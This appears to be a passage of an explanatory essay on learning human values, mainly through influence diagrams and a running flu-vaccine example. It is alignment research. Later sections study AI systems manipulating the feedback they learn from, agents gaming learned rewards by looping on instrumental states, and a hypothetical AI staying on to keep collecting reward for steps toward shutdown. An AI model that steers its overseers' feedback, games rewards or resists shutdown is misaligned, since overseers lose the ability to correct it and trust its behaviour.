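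Another possible explanation is that inconsistent choices arise when habits overrule deliberate decisions. A page on LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI, cites this idea in discussing how to learn utilities, along with the suggestion that neuroscience might predict when habits win out.

The mistake may also be in the observer's diagram. A system can hold several complete diagrams of Miriam and give more probability to those that predict her behaviour. If none predicts it well, the system can change what one of them assumes about her options, beliefs or wants, and weigh the new version against the others. For example, if the clinic had closed without the system's knowledge, changing her options in the diagram would explain the missed vaccination without changing her utilities.

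### Ratings, comparisons and reasons

Other kinds of feedback enter the model as further observed nodes. They differ in which of the unknowns they depend on:

| Feedback | How the model treats it | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Softmax over expected utilities | Utilities, beliefs and links together |
| Comparison of two outcomes | Softmax over the two outcomes' utilities | The difference between two utilities |
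| Rating | A utility plus random error | One utility |
| Stated reason | More likely if the link it mentions is real | A link |

If Miriam says she would rather have twelve injections than one bout of flu, the system learns that her ratio is probably above 12. Unlike her choice about the vaccine, this comparison does not depend on how well she thinks the vaccine works.

*Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first published in 2000) treats a rating as the person's true utility plus a normally distributed random error. Suppose that, on the scale where an injection counts for 5 points, people mind flu by 60 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If ratings also have a typical error of 20 points and Miriam rates flu at 100, the best estimate of how much she minds it is 80, halfway between her rating and the average. A second rating of 100 would raise the estimate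 to 87, but only if its error were independent of the first rating's error.

Chajewska and Koller learn the prior from a database of other people's utilities. They assume the population contains several types of people, each with its own way of splitting total utility into a sum of smaller parts. Influence diagrams with several utility nodes can represent these sums directly.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) use a prior over a person's utilities to decide which questions are worth asking. Their example of prenatal testing shows why a good prior saves effort. Each outcome combines the type of test, the health of the fetus, whether the pregnancy is lost, what the parents know and the chance of a later pregnancy. Even after simplification there were 66 outcomes, and interviewers could cover about ten an hour, so a full interview would take more than six hours. People's answers also became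 much less consistent after the first few questions.

A stated reason can distinguish between explanations that a choice leaves equally probable. Suppose a system observes that a woman has had the vaccine and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two explanations, that she wanted to avoid flu or that she wanted to see her friend the nurse. If the vaccine is worth a net 15 points under both explanations, softmax gives her choice the same probability under both, so each explanation stays at 0.5.

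She then says that she can't face another January in bed. Suppose 80% of people who want to avoid flu would say something like this, and so would 20% of people who came to see a friend, since flu is the more respectable reason to give. The probability that she wanted to avoid flu rises to 0.8. Her remark still does not give a value for $L$.

The reasons a person gives can also indicate what kind of link they have in mind. If Daniel says he likes to see a low heart rate because it means he is getting fitter, the system has evidence that he values it as a sign of fitness. A rating of how pleased he is would not reveal this.

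### Language models as interpreters

To use such a remark, a system needs the probability that the person would make it under each explanation. The example above assumed those probabilities. Recent systems use a language model to interpret the remark and an explicit Bayesian model to update the probability of each explanation. For instance, some of the models that *AutoToM* builds include what a person says as well as what she does.

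*QuickLAP* (2025) combines remarks with physical corrections to a semi-autonomous machine. One language model identifies the features that a remark is about, and another estimates how their weights should change. When the interpretation is uncertain, the update relies more on the physical correction. The remarks help because a push on a robot's arm may change its speed, height and distance from a table at once, and a remark can show which of these the person cared about.

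Ordinary choices have the same ambiguity. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State, probably for its small classes and not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. The method takes many pairs of options and asks a language model for reasons to choose each one, then groups the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. It represents a person's utility as a weighted sum of these dimensions.

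Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose. Another saw three inferences that the model had drawn from each choice and could keep or remove them, and the remaining group could change each inference on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table gives the gain in accuracy on choices the model had not seen, in percentage points:

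| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions, against ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keeping or removing inferences, against choices alone | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Changing inferences on the scale, against choices alone | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The −0.7 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. People's corrections helped most when the model had few choices to learn from, and so the least evidence about which feature mattered.

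For film choices, ten dimensions picked only because the options varied most along them predicted about as well as the named ones, so the named dimensions' gain over random ones in that case need not come from the reasons. People preferred the profiles that used their corrections, in every condition, including the one where corrections did not improve accuracy. A person's approval of a model of her values is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts her choices.

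Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, built a system that recommends investment portfolios and combines several kinds of feedback in one calculation. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights on the dimensions a client cares about, such as risk or fees, and gives each set a probability. Comparisons and free text both update these probabilities. If a client says "I love volatility", a language model scores the remark against each dimension, and the system raises the probability of the weights that fit. The client can also state firm rules, which exclude portfolios, and a remark that fits no existing dimension can lead the system to propose a new one.

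The tests used five types of simulated client, 75 portfolios and 50 runs of 15 questions for each type. They measured regret, the utility a client loses by taking the recommended portfolio instead of the best one. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, two earlier systems. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90% lower than theirs.

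GUIDE's early lead does not come from the free text. A version that asked only for comparisons, but kept the survey-based prior and the search for relevant dimensions, started at 0.279, while versions without those two components started above 0.44. The full system's later questions sometimes worsened estimates that were already good. For two of the five client types, the comparison-only version ended with lower regret.

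The gap between GUIDE and the earlier systems is also hard to interpret, because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 as its language model and the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. In addition, the simulated clients' hidden utilities were weighted sums of portfolio features, much like the utilities GUIDE assumes. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

Another option is to train the language model to do the updating itself. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) studies this in a task where an assistant recommends flights to a user whose utility is a weighted sum of four flight features. An ideal assistant revises its beliefs about the weights after every round. The paper compares training on that assistant's recommendations with training on the correct answers.

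The utilities in *From Weights to Words*, GUIDE and the flight task attach directly to features of the options. None of these models has a chance node between a feature and what the person wants it for, so they leave out the person's reasons, as the single scores did for Miriam and her neighbour. If a GUIDE client dislikes volatile investments because she may have to sell them next year to pay for a house, her weight on volatility will be out of date as soon as she postpones the purchase by ten years.

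## What can feedback not settle?

Feedback about the vaccine cannot settle whether Miriam chooses it because she dreads flu or because she strongly believes the vaccine works, but a different kind of question can. Other uncertainties remain no matter how much feedback a system collects, and removing them requires assumptions about how people make mistakes, what they believe or what their words refer to. An AI system can also influence the feedback it learns from.

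### Separating beliefs from utilities

So far the system has known what Miriam believes about flu and has had to learn only her utilities. Suppose it knows neither. Miriam has a sister who thinks flu is twice as likely as Miriam does and minds it half as much:

| | Miriam | Her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of flu without the vaccine | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Believed chance of flu with the vaccine | 0.1 | 0.2 |
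| Utility of flu | −100 | −50 |
| Expected utility with the vaccine | −15 | −15 |
| Expected utility without it | −30 | −30 |

The sisters make the same choice about the vaccine whatever the injection costs. For each of them, the benefit is how much she believes the vaccine reduces her risk, multiplied by how bad she considers flu. This is 0.2 × 100 for Miriam and 0.4 × 50 for her sister. Both products are 20, and the sisters' choices reveal only the product. If they learned that this year's vaccine works half as well, and each halved her own estimate of the risk reduction, they would still make the same choice.

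The difference matters to an assistant that knows more about flu than Miriam and her sister do. Suppose the vaccine really lowers the risk by 0.2, and a longer journey raises the cost of the injection to 15. By Miriam's values, the vaccine is worth 20 − 15 = 5 points. By her sister's values, it is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the assistant should advise the sister to stay at home, even though the two women have always acted alike.

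Economists face the same problem. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) describes the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Many players offer half. Researchers have read this as a preference for fairness, but a selfish player who expects low offers to be refused will also offer half. Manski combines two sets of preferences, selfish and fair, with three sets of beliefs about which offers will be accepted, and four of the six combinations lead to an even split.

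Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski finds that implausible, because a student estimating what a degree is worth faces the same problem as labour economists, who still disagree about the answer. The alternative is to ask people for their probabilities.

A system could also ask each sister whether she would rather have twelve injections than one bout of flu. Twelve injections subtract 60 points, so Miriam would say yes and her sister would say no. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) gives a general procedure of this kind. It determines the utilities from choices between options that do not depend on the uncertain event, then infers the beliefs from comparisons between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds.

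For example, in a winter without the vaccine, the system could let each sister choose between a small prize if she catches flu and a lottery with a 45% chance of the same prize. Miriam would choose the lottery and her sister would bet on flu. This test assumes that the prize is worth as much to someone in bed with flu as to someone who is well.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a rational person's choices alone can determine both her probabilities and her utilities. But Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, points out that the theorem needs her choices among every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, many of which make no sense. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much to find out before they choose. An observer who does not know what they believed beforehand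 can still recover part of their utility function, but only certain features of the rest.

A small number of questions may not help much, even if they are the right type. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents that choose by softmax and tried to recover their beliefs and utilities from 50 choices. Replacing 25 of these with choices between lotteries with stated odds makes the utilities recoverable in principle, but in practice it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by about 0.8% and did not make the estimates measurably more accurate. But Helzner had not picked the lotteries to be informative about utilities. A system could look for more informative questions, like the one about twelve injections, which separates the sisters at once because 60 lies between 50 and 100.

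### Wants and mistakes

Suppose a system knows exactly what Miriam would do in every possible situation. It still could not deduce what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. Whatever reward function one picks, some planner turns it into her actual behaviour. At least four kinds of explanation therefore fit everything Miriam does:

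- She wants to avoid flu and chooses fairly well.
- She wants to catch flu and chooses as badly as she would choose well under the first explanation.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does in each situation, and succeeds every time.
- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.

The softmax rule shows how the second explanation works. It uses utilities only through the product $\beta \times EU$, so reversing the sign of $\beta$ and of every utility leaves every probability the same. Modellers exclude this explanation only by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what is better for them.

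When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since a program only has to add two minus signs. The last two are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can build them from a description of the behaviour.

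The first explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify all of a person's biases. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument that the first explanation is more complex is informal, but the rest has been proved for any reasonable programming language.

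More observation would not help, because the explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Asking Miriam what she wants would not help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and a system can learn from it only by assuming some connection between what people say and what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They think people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

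The result shows that values cannot be learned without assumptions, but the necessary assumptions may not be hard to find. For example, assuming that "people usually try to avoid illness" would exclude the second explanation. Describing the biases accurately is harder, and a wrong description leads to a different kind of error.

### When the model is wrong

Steinhardt (2018), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model misspecified if no choice of parameter values would make it match reality. Such a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about latent variables. A variable labelled "the utility function" may therefore not represent a person's utilities, and more data does not fix this. In Steinhardt's example, a model infers shoppers' utilities from the drinks they buy but has no variable for the weather, although people prefer cold drinks on warm days. The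 model may explain the preference by something else that varies with temperature, or underestimate how strongly people prefer one drink to another.

If the system's influence diagram had no node for the friendship between Miriam's neighbour and the nurse, the system would infer from the neighbour's choice that flu is at least 25 points bad for her, although she does not mind it at all. Each further visit she made to the clinic would make the system more confident in this mistaken estimate.

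Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many different circumstances, including ones that someone creates deliberately. For instance, the system would wrongly predict that the neighbour would stay at home if the vaccine stopped working. This test can expose a missing node, but it cannot distinguish among Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, because those make the same predictions everywhere.

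### What a person's values refer to

People mostly value things they infer and never observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. In an influence diagram, the parents of a person's utility nodes are therefore often latent variables in her own model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asks what these variables correspond to in reality, or in an AI system's model, which is different and may be better. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because, to the person, the variables feel like pointers to real things.

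The problem arises even for someone who reasons perfectly. Her choices depend on her estimates of the latent variables, but she cares about their true values. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some worlds a genocide is taking place, but people notice it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may learn from their rankings that they want genocides kept out of the news.

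A person's choices also give no evidence of how much she values things she cannot affect. She may care about the happiness of strangers she will never meet, but if none of her options affects them, a system will not learn this by watching her choose.

Wentworth thinks this is worse than the problem Steinhardt describes. Designers can improve the AI's model of the world, but they cannot choose the person's. If the AI uses her model, it will repeat her mistakes about cause and effect. If it uses its own, that model may not include the variables she cares about.

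Demski gives the example of depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms. Many psychologists instead think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system with a detailed model of those problems might have no node for depression. If a person then says "I want my depression to go away", the system has no node to attach that utility to. One bad response would be to make her believe that her depression has gone.

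Wentworth suggests translating between the two models. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and proposes that the system instead use whatever model the person would trust to track what she cares about. People do this when they trust a psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed they are. The system should aim for estimates that agree with the truth as she conceives of it. If it aimed to agree with her estimates, it could succeed by misleading her.

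She may still be unable to decide some cases. Demski imagines someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that ghosts did not exist, they might keep their other values, drop every value they had justified by ghosts, or sort through them one by one. They would not trust their first reaction to be right, so a system should not treat it as the answer.

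### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If a system knew what a person believed when she gave feedback, it could interpret the feedback correctly even when she was wrong. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this would be enough to recover her values. They assume that she cares about certain features of what an AI system does, and that each feature $\omega$ has a fixed weight $R_\omega$ for her. The true value of a course of events $\xi$ and the rating she gives after an observation $o$ are then

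$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Here $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly the feature is really present, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly she believes it is present. The function $G$ is called the return function. The system has to infer the weights from her ratings.

In one of their examples, an evaluator rates blocks of computer code. The numbers show how strongly she believes each feature to be present:

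| Block | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block D contains a security flaw, but she missed it. The first column is all zeros, so her weight for security flaws never affects her ratings. The system could give that weight any value, including a positive one that would lead it to write flawed code on purpose. If it wrongly assumed she had seen the flaw in D, it would conclude that she doesn't mind security flaws, because she rated D as if it had none.

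Now she also rates a block E, which is valid and has an obvious security flaw but neither of the other two features. As far as she can see, E differs from D only in having the flaw, so the flaw's weight is exactly her rating of E minus her rating of D. The system can now recover all four weights, even though she still hasn't noticed the flaw in D.

In general, the ambiguity exists only if some change to the weights would leave every rating the same but alter the true value of something the AI could do. Such a change is ruled out if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted combination of feature patterns that the evaluator sometimes believes she sees. This condition fails if a problem can occur that she would never notice in any example. Prior knowledge about the weights can sometimes make up for missing examples.

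The ambiguity does not depend on her actual ratings, so designers could check whether a set of examples is sufficient before asking her about any of them. But they would need to know which features she cares about, how strongly each is really present, and what she believes about every example. Lang and Forré show that an exact model is unnecessary if a broader one can represent all the same values and ratings and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they call this proposal preliminary and do not test it.

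### Partial and complete feedback

Ratings and choices cover only some of what a system has learned, which Demski calls partial feedback. The trainer gives feedback on some propositions, and the system fills in the others by guessing what would explain that feedback. In reinforcement learning, for example, the system receives only rewards and sense data. With complete feedback, a trainer could correct anything. Demski defines complete feedback for logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to statements by having simulated traders bet on them and using the market prices as the probabilities. Feedback is complete if the trainer can add any trader to the market.

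Demski does not apply the distinction to influence diagrams, so the definitions here are new. Feedback on a diagram is partial if a person can supply values only for observed nodes, such as her choices and ratings. It is complete if she can correct any node, arrow or table, including those the system inferred. With complete feedback, Daniel could delete an arrow from his low resting heart rate to feeling well, or move a utility from one node to another.

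Demski argues that partial feedback can never rule out every bad hypothesis. Suppose Daniel rates how he feels each evening. In one diagram, his utility depends on feeling well, and his ratings are evidence of how he feels. In another, his utility depends on the ratings themselves. Both diagrams predict the same ratings, so no rating can be evidence against the second. A system that accepted the second diagram would have reason to get high ratings by any means. With complete feedback, Daniel could delete the arrow from his rating to his utility.

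Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety but far from sufficient, since trainers must still recognise the bad hypotheses. Recognising them would be easier in a small diagram with labelled nodes than in a large neural network. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found, with films, that a person's corrections do not always help.

In the discussion of Demski's proposal, a critic objected to giving feedback on a system's beliefs. Training keeps those beliefs accurate by adjusting them to fit the evidence, so if someone edits in a false one, training will tend to undo or bypass the edit. The critic did not have this worry about feedback on the system's goals.

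Demski replied that training for accurate prediction does not make a system harmless, because predictions can affect the world and a system can learn to use them as actions. If the system can represent enough hypotheses, some of them will use predictions this way, and accuracy alone will not exclude them. The critic answered that the system's world model need not be so flexible and could be just a Bayesian network, an influence diagram with only chance nodes.

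When a diagram models someone's values, the system can meet much of the objection by keeping two sets of probabilities, its own and the person's. If Miriam changes the figure for how well the vaccine works, that is good evidence of what she believes, but the system need not change its own estimate. Her corrections to the utility tables describe what she values, so they do not conflict with any data about flu.

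### When the AI affects the feedback

Feedback is also a node in the diagram, and its parents include the AI system's own actions. Miriam's answers about flu depend partly on how the system asks. If the system does better when she gives a particular answer, it may have an incentive to steer her towards it.

Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about how serious this is. Armstrong described a system that counts home delivery as what a person wants if she says "home delivery" when asked. Such a system would force her to say it if it could. Christiano replied that this is an unnatural way to set up the problem. In the usual Bayesian approach, a person's preferences exist before the system does anything and partly cause what she says. The system's actions can therefore change what she says but not those preferences.

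A calculation for Miriam shows why this removes the incentive. Suppose the system thinks flu is equally likely to be 100 or 10 points bad for her. Asked neutrally, she would call flu dreadful with probability 0.8 if it is 100 points bad and 0.2 if it is 10. If she does call it dreadful, the system's probability for 100 rises to 0.8, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.2. Both answers are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5, and the system cannot expect the question to move its estimate in either direction.

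Now suppose the system first shows her alarming pictures, after which she would call flu dreadful with probability 0.9 in both cases. A system that understood this would learn nothing from her answer, and its probability would stay at 0.5. Christiano argued that a system that did not understand the effect of the pictures would have no reason to show them to influence her answer.

Armstrong answered that nobody had proposed a decent model of how preferences lead to words, and that a Bayesian system with a bad model can still go badly wrong. If the system assumes people are perfectly rational, and someone at gunpoint says they are blissfully happy, it will conclude that they enjoy being threatened. Christiano agreed that specifying the model is very difficult.

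Christiano's argument is about deliberate manipulation, but influence can also be accidental. If the system showed Miriam the pictures for some other reason and interpreted her answer as if it had asked neutrally, its probability for 100 would rise on average to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The argument also assumes that her preferences stay fixed. If the system can change them, it may replace them with ones that are easy to satisfy. Demski considers having it serve only her current values, which would give it no reason to change her later ones. But its goals would then shift whenever hers did. If it instead served the values she had when it started running, it might resist her later changes of mind.

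Another proposal is to delete the manipulative paths from the system's model before it decides, so that it plans as if it could not influence her in those ways. This can produce plans that make no sense. For example, if two people in a room are equally easy to sway but the system treats one as immune, it will plan for them to react differently to the same words.

In the proposal for complete feedback, Demski calls feedback legitimate if the system did not get it by manipulating people. The system accepts the feedback it has already received, but trainers teach it not to trust future feedback that it could get only through manipulation. It also has to help keep feedback legitimate. This does not fully prevent manipulation, because a manipulative hypothesis that starts with enough influence could lead trainers to reinforce it.

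The trainers would also have to teach the system what counts as manipulation, because the arrows in a diagram do not show it. Telling Miriam how well the vaccine works and frightening her with pictures both change her answer about having it, and the diagram shows each as an arrow from the system's action to that answer.

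## What goes wrong when a means is mistaken for an end?

An AI system that makes this mistake keeps pursuing the means even when it no longer serves the end. If the means is easy to repeat, the system may never reach the end. The means does lead to the end in these cases, but the system's model leaves out the arrow between them. With a flu vaccine, for example, the model attaches the utility of avoiding flu to the vaccine itself.

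### Vaccinating someone who is immune

Suppose a system has worked out from Miriam's choices that the vaccine is worth a net 15 points to her. It stores the 15 in a utility node whose only parent is *Vaccine*, and its diagram has no node for flu. One autumn Miriam is already immune, because she has just recovered from this year's strain. Her chance of flu is now zero with or without the vaccine, so an injection would give her a sore arm and nothing else:

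| | Miriam's utility | Utility in the system's diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Has the vaccine | −5 | 15 |
| Does not have it | 0 | 0 |

The system books the injection, and Miriam loses 5 points. The loss is larger if the system can repeat the mistake. If it counts 15 points for every injection, it gives ten injections in one winter a score of 150. In an ordinary winter, the first injection is worth 15 to her and she loses 5 on each of the other nine, so the true total is 15 − 45 = −30. The system also has no reason to improve the ventilation in her office, because that would protect her from flu without vaccinating her.

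In chess, it is easy to avoid mistaking a means for an end. Van Roy explains in *Reward Learning* (2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, that a player cares about keeping the queen only to the extent that it helps them win. A programmer can therefore give 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Nobody can write down all of a person's ends this way, so a system has to learn them, and it will probably get some slightly wrong.

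### How small a mistake is enough

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much harm a slight confusion of means and ends can do. They imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes their taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she chose them for her health.

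Their model uses reinforcement learning. The true reward $r(s)$ is the terminal value of state $s$, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step in the long run. The value $V_*(s)$ is the extra total reward, compared with that average, that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and acts in the best way. It therefore includes instrumental value. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if

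$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

for some $c > 0$ and some constant $k$. These two numbers only change the unit and the zero point, which are arbitrary. The number $\beta$, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states:

- The **common state** has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with probability $\epsilon$ at each step.
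- The **instrumental goal** comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The **terminal goal** has a large reward, $M$. After one step there, the agent returns to the common state.

Van Roy uses $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$ in the example. The best policy always moves on. A full round takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 1.12 points per step. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues count this policy as severe misalignment.

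We can compare the states by setting the value of the common state to zero. At the terminal goal, the agent collects 20 points instead of the usual 1.12 and then returns to the common state, so the terminal goal's value is 20 − 1.12 ≈ 18.9. At the instrumental goal, the agent loses 1 point, forgoes the usual 1.12 and moves on to the terminal goal, so the instrumental goal's value is 18.9 − 1 − 1.12 ≈ 16.8. The instrumental goal is therefore almost as valuable as the terminal goal, even though its own reward is negative.

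When $\beta$ is 0.15, the learned reward is 0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × 16.8 = 1.66 at the instrumental goal and 19.83 at the terminal goal. The agent would earn (1.66 + 19.83)/17 = 1.26 learned points per step by making full rounds, but it earns 1.66 by staying at the instrumental goal, so it stays there forever and its true average is −1. When $\beta$ is 0.1, staying earns only 0.78 and the agent still behaves correctly.

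In this case the behaviour changes when $\beta$ passes 0.126. When $\epsilon$ is small and $M$ is large, the threshold is roughly $\epsilon + 1/M$, so it shrinks as the end becomes rarer and more valuable. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, conflation of just over 1% is enough to change the behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof in the extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), uses the bounds $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, which are stricter than necessary.

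### Where the harm is large

The example is so sensitive because the agent can't often visit the state with the highest reward (even the best policy spends only one step in 17 there), but it can spend nearly all its time in a state with high value and a reward well below average. The same is true of Miriam's case if the system can book unlimited injections. She can get through a winter without flu only once a year, but she can have an unnecessary injection on any day.

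The same pattern appeared in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the reward for finishing only once, but it could stand on the ladder indefinitely.

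Marklund and colleagues also describe an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A system that values the short exercises for their own sake might set them forever, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. Similarly, if someone wants an AI system to shut down and it is rewarded for steps towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep taking those steps.

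It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards. The ladder is evidence, but a game that ends at the goal is close to the worst case.

### Does approval express reward, value or advantage?

Learned rewards can contain instrumental value because people look ahead when they give feedback. In the usual method, a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the system assumes that she prefers the clip with the higher sum of rewards. If she also cares where each clip leaves the agent, the system can only attribute that preference to the rewards in the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that conflation is complete, with the learned reward equal to $V_*$ plus a constant, if the system has unlimited comparisons between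 single steps from the same state and these comparisons together connect all the states. In their example with $\epsilon = 1/15$, the goal is worth reaching only if $M$ is above 1, and the agent gets stuck whenever $M$ is above 1.08.

Approval may also express advantage, which is how much better an act is than what the agent would otherwise do:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after act $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the total to expect from $s$ under the policy that serves as the standard. Suppose an assistant books Miriam's vaccine in half of all winters, so that her usual expected utility is −22.5. Her approval could then mean four things:

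| What her approval measures | Booking the vaccine | Not booking it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −5 | 0 |
| Total value | −15 | −30 |
| Advantage over the assistant's usual behaviour | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| Advantage over the best behaviour | 0 | −15 |

If the assistant starts booking the vaccine every winter, the third row's figure for booking falls from 7.5 to 0. Miriam may stop praising the assistant because she now expects it to book. A system that uses praise as its reward signal would infer that she no longer cares about the vaccine.

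This question predates today's language models. *TAMER*, a method from 2009, had an agent predict a trainer's approval and maximise it as a reward. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues instead that approval is close to an advantage over the agent's current behaviour. According to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), trainers tend to approve of decisions that improve on the agent's recent ones and disapprove of worse ones. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), takes the main lesson of this early work to be that human feedback is not a reward in the technical sense.

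Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested the fourth reading against the usual assumption. They measured regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best behaviour, or its total advantage with the sign reversed. One example compares a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the car has not hit the wall yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

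In the experiment, people learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost 1 or 2. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people after exclusions. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, with an average prediction error (cross-entropy) of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. With many preferences to learn from, the system learned near-optimal driving whether it assumed people chose by regret or by summed reward, but it needed fewer preferences when it assumed regret. The participants had been taught the rewards and had practised driving, so they could judge good driving better than people can judge an unfamiliar task.

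### Why mistaking advantage for reward is safer

If people's preferences express regret but a system assumes they express summed rewards, it learns advantages and uses them as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this does no harm if the advantages are exact. The best act in every state has an advantage of zero and every other act has a negative one, so an agent gets the highest total by always choosing the best act.

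The three-state example shows the difference. These are the average points per step that an agent collects under each reading, again with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$:

| What the agent treats as reward | Always moving on | Staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.12 | −1 |
| Value | 2.10 | 16.8 |
| Advantage over the best behaviour | 0 | −2.12 |

An agent rewarded according to value is rewarded for being in a promising state, so it has an incentive to stay there. Staying has a negative advantage, however, because it wastes the opportunity to move on.

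Learned advantages are never exact. Adding the same constant to every score does not change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the right constant cannot be learned from them. If some loop of behaviour has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when the person wants it to continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small simulated worlds, with artificial preferences based on regret. They compared an agent that used the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loops correctly predicted which would do better. Adding clips from after a task has ended, when nothing more can be gained or lost, brought the highest learned advantage in each state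 closer to zero.

They also offer an explanation for why the usual assumption has worked for chatbots. Standard training treats each reply as a separate decision and favours the reply with the highest score. Because it doesn't add up scores over a conversation, it makes no difference whether the score is a reward or an advantage.

### Scoring the steps of a long task

Mistaking a means for an end can also cause problems when developers train a model on long tasks and add up scores for its intermediate steps. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers. One AI judge scored each step, and a separate process scored the finished work. When the step scores had a fixed weight throughout training, they kept rising while the model completed fewer tasks and its finished work got worse. The model reasoned at excessive length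 and made redundant tool calls.

The step scores were still useful early in training, because they taught the model to use its tools and look at the footage. Phasing them out between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates gave the best overall result, 0.447. Training on finished work alone gave 0.413, and the result before training was 0.284. The benefit was largest on the longest tasks.

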